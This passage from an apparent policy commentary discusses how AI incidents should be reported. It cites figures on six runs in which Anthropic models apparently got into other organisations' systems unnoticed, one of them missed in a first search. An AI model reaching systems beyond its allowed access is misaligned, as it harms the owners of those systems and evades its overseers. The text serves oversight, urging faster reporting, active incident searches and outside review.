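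Anthropic's July figures include a denominator, so readers can calculate a rate: six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate was presumably higher among runs that actually had internet access, so a regulator should ask for that number too. Incidents involving frontier models also need to be reported faster than the self-driving incidents, which took an average of 170 days.

Near-miss reviews should actively search for incidents, since the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. They should also involve outsiders. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident, and staff found the relevant records only while assembling material for METR. The first published explanation should be provisional, with a date for revisiting it. Anthropic said in September that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models believed. Anyone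 who read only the July account would still think that the main problem was an open internet connection.
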